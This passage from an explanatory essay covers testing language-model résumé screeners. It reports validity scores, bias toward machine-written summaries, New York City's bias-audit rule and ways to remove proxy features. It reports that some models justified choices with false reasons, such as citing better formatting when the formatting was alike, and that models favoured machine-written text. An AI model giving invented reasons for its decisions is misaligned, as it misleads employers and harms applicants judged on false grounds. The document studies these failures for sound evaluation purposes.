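$$\frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{(c^+,\,c^-) \in S} \mathbf{1}\left[P(c^+, c^-) = c^+\right].$$

Over a set $E$ of equal pairs, *discriminant validity* is the share in which it abstains:

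$$\frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{(c_A,\,c_B) \in E} \mathbf{1}\left[P(c_A, c_B) = \bot\right].$$

The table shows the results for nine models. Each range covers résumés written by two different language models. The last column is for software engineering jobs only.

| Model | Better candidate chosen, $k = 1$ | Better candidate chosen, $k = 3$ | Abstained on equal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87–0.93 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
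| GPT-5 | 0.83–0.90 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.82–0.88 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.73–0.84 | 0.95–0.99 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.74–0.82 | 0.96–0.99 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 0.66–0.73 | 0.91–0.95 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64–0.67 | 0.73–0.81 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.50–0.59 | 0.86–0.97 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.44–0.50 | 0.76–0.88 | 0.96 |

Claude Sonnet 4 did best overall, with an average criterion validity of 0.96. Larger and newer models generally did better, so models released since would probably score higher. Differences of one qualification matter most in practice because popular jobs attract many similar applicants.

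The two measures should be read together, because a model that always abstained would score 1 on equal pairs and 0 on unequal ones. Llama 3.3 70B leans towards abstaining, which accounted for 94% of its errors on unequal pairs. For Claude Sonnet 4 the share was 93%, so it chose the weaker candidate in only about 0.3% of pairs. Llama 3.1 8B did so in roughly 18%. An employer who lets the model pass difficult cases to a person would care mostly about these wrong choices, but many screening systems have to produce a ranking and can't abstain.

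Across all jobs, most models abstained on fewer than 90% of equal pairs that carried demographic signals. Some justified a choice with false reasons, such as better formatting when the formatting was alike. A consistent preference for one group is better evidence of reliance on race or sex than failure to abstain, which could also result from differences in the two résumés' wording. When the signals were explicit, models wrongly preferred White men in 14% of equal pairs and the other groups in 24% on average. When forced to choose, the models also selected White men least often, though GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. Castleman and colleagues suggest that training against bias may have over-corrected.

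Scores fell by 0.09 on average when the researchers built pairs from real résumés posted on Reddit, so the main results are somewhat optimistic. The test also relies on the job advertisement for its "known answer". If an employer lists a degree that the work doesn't require, a model that favours applicants with the degree scores well on the test and still picks the wrong people.

### Models that prefer their own writing

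Many applicants now use language models to write their résumés, and many employers use them to screen résumés. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether a model favours text it wrote. They took 2,245 résumés that people had written before such models were common. For each one, a language model wrote a new opening summary from the rest of the résumé. They then gave the same model only the two summaries, in random order, and asked it to choose the stronger one.

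The bias is the share of pairs in which the model chooses its own version minus the share in which it chooses the human one. Since it must choose one of them, a bias of $b$ means that it chooses its own in $(1 + b)/2$ of pairs. GPT-4o had a bias of 82% after statistical controls for length, tone, vocabulary and other features of the writing, so it would choose its own version in 91% of comparable pairs. The five larger models had biases of 67% to 82%. Of the smaller ones, Mistral-7B had a bias of 28% and the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 had 11.6%.

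Clear writing may be a legitimate reason to prefer a summary, and such controls measure quality only indirectly, so 18 people also judged samples of the pairs. Three models consistently chose their own summaries even when the judges preferred the original. The effect was weaker but still present when the models only polished the applicant's summary instead of replacing it.

It is less certain whether this is *self*-preference. In comparisons between two models' summaries, GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's writing to its own, and Llama 3.3 70B showed little preference either way. With human judgments as the measure of quality, none of the three models significantly favoured its own text over another model's. A general preference for machine-written prose explains the results about as well as self-preference does. Testing whether GPT-4o also prefers DeepSeek's summaries to human ones would help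 distinguish these explanations. Applicants would benefit from using any good model if the preference is general, but only from using the employer's model if it is self-preference.

Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. Each pool contained two versions of five candidates, one with a summary written by a human and one with a summary written by the evaluator, and the evaluator picked four of the ten. Depending on the occupation, the machine-written versions were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted. Real applicants differ in their qualifications as well as their prose, so style would probably affect fewer selections in a real pool.

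They tried two repairs that need no retraining. One tells the evaluator to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote the text. The other adds two small models with little self-preference and takes a majority vote.

| Evaluator | Bias before | After the instruction | After majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79% | 30% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

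If the two added models voted by coin flip, majority voting would still achieve most of the improvement in the last column. The two models would agree with each other half of the time, outvoting the evaluator or confirming it at random, and the evaluator would decide the remaining cases. Any bias would therefore fall by exactly half, to 41%, 40% and 36%, but the preference for better candidates would also halve. Xu and colleagues didn't test whether the panel still recognises the better candidate. The constructed pairs from Castleman and colleagues would be a good way to find out.

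### What New York City's bias audit measures

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, forbids employers to use an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) specifies the calculations. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates the share of each sex and each racial or ethnic group that the tool selects, and does the same for combinations such as Asian women. The *impact ratio* is

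$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}.$$

In the notice's example, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the ratio for women is 0.979. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median score for all applicants instead of the selection rate. The employer must publish the ratios, but the rule sets no minimum.

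These numbers can't reveal the faults described above. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and half of each group sends a PDF. If the tool selects 60% of the PDFs and 20% of the other files, it selects 40% of the men and 40% of the women, so the impact ratio is 1. A tool that chose at random would also have a ratio close to 1 in a large sample. The audit covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so it would also miss a preference for machine-written summaries unless some groups used language models more than others.

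Conversely, a low ratio doesn't show that a tool relies on anything irrelevant, because the groups of applicants may differ in qualifications. A public commenter on the department's draft rules objected that the audit treats any difference between groups as bias. Castleman and colleagues present their framework as a way to measure validity and fairness "as required by" laws like this one, but the rule doesn't require validity to be measured.

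The calculations have weaknesses even as a check on group differences. If an employer interviews only the top 5% of applicants, the share of each group scoring above the median is a poor guide to who gets an interview. Ratios for small groups are unstable. In the notice's second example, Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33 because 3 of 12 scored above the median, and the rule doesn't require the auditor to state the margin of error. Many tools fall outside the law because it applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

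Enforcement has been weak as well. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller covered the city's enforcement of the law up to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. The staff also made test calls to the city's complaints line, and 75% never reached the responsible department.

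The department agreed to most of the recommendations, including one to interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm briefing from November, reports that the department now has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decision-making is one of its priorities. Stricter enforcement would produce more accurate impact ratios, but it would not detect reliance on file format unless the city also required perturbation tests.

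### Repair when the labels are past decisions

Some of these faults have simple repairs. A developer can convert every résumé to plain text before scoring it, so that the model never receives the file format, and can delete links and email addresses. The developer should then repeat the perturbation test, because line breaks in text extracted from a PDF may still reveal the original format.

Deletion works less well for features that leave traces throughout a document. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned a program for rating job applicants. Amazon had trained it on ten years of résumés, mostly from men, and it had learned to mark down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in the name of a women's chess club. Engineers made the program neutral to such terms, but this didn't guarantee that it wouldn't discriminate in other ways. It also reportedly favoured verbs that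 were more common on men's résumés, such as "executed".

An invented example shows why proxies like these persist. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women applied to a company, and half of each group could do the job well. Managers hired 60% of the able men, 20% of the able women and nobody else, which makes 300 men and 100 women. A developer deletes every explicit reference to sex from the applications, but 40% of the women and 5% of the men mention a certain hobby. Managers hired 12% of the applicants who mentioned the hobby and 22% of those who didn't. A model trained to predict the managers' decisions therefore becomes more accurate if it gives lower scores to applicants who mention the hobby.

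Deleting gendered words worked better on the biographies in Bias in Bios, where the rest of the text was enough to identify each person's profession. In the company's data, ability doesn't fully explain who got hired, so anything that reveals an applicant's sex helps predict the label.

Joint balancing weakens this incentive without removing it. The developer reweights the records until 20% of the men and 20% of the women are hires. But 44% of the rejected women are able, compared with 29% of the rejected men, and balancing gives all rejected applicants of the same sex the same weight. In the balanced data, managers hire 47% of able men and 36% of able women, a much smaller gap than the original 60% and 20%, but a model can still gain by guessing an applicant's sex. To close the gap, the developer would have to balance sex and hiring decisions separately among able and less able applicants,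 but nobody recorded who was able.

Balancing is more promising when the managers ignored the feature. For example, a recruitment agency with strong candidates may have sent all its résumés in one template, so that the template predicts hiring even though no manager cared about it. But managers still decide after reading the résumé, so the input causes the label, and in such cases a classifier trained on balanced data may still use the shortcut. Only a perturbation test of the retrained model can show whether it does.

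Training a model on later performance reviews instead of hiring decisions introduces selective labels, because only the people who got the job have reviews. If the company held women to a higher standard, the women it hired may be better on average than the men it hired, and a model could learn to favour women for that reason alone.

Constructed résumé pairs could supply training labels that don't depend on any manager's preferences. A developer could randomly assign names, templates and writing styles to the stronger and weaker résumés, which would make these features independent of the label without discarding any data. Castleman and colleagues used their pairs only for testing, so it is unknown how well such pairs would work for training. The model would also learn to follow the job advertisement, including any requirements irrelevant to the work. The employer would have to hire some applicants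 who don't meet the requirements and see how they do to find out which requirements matter.
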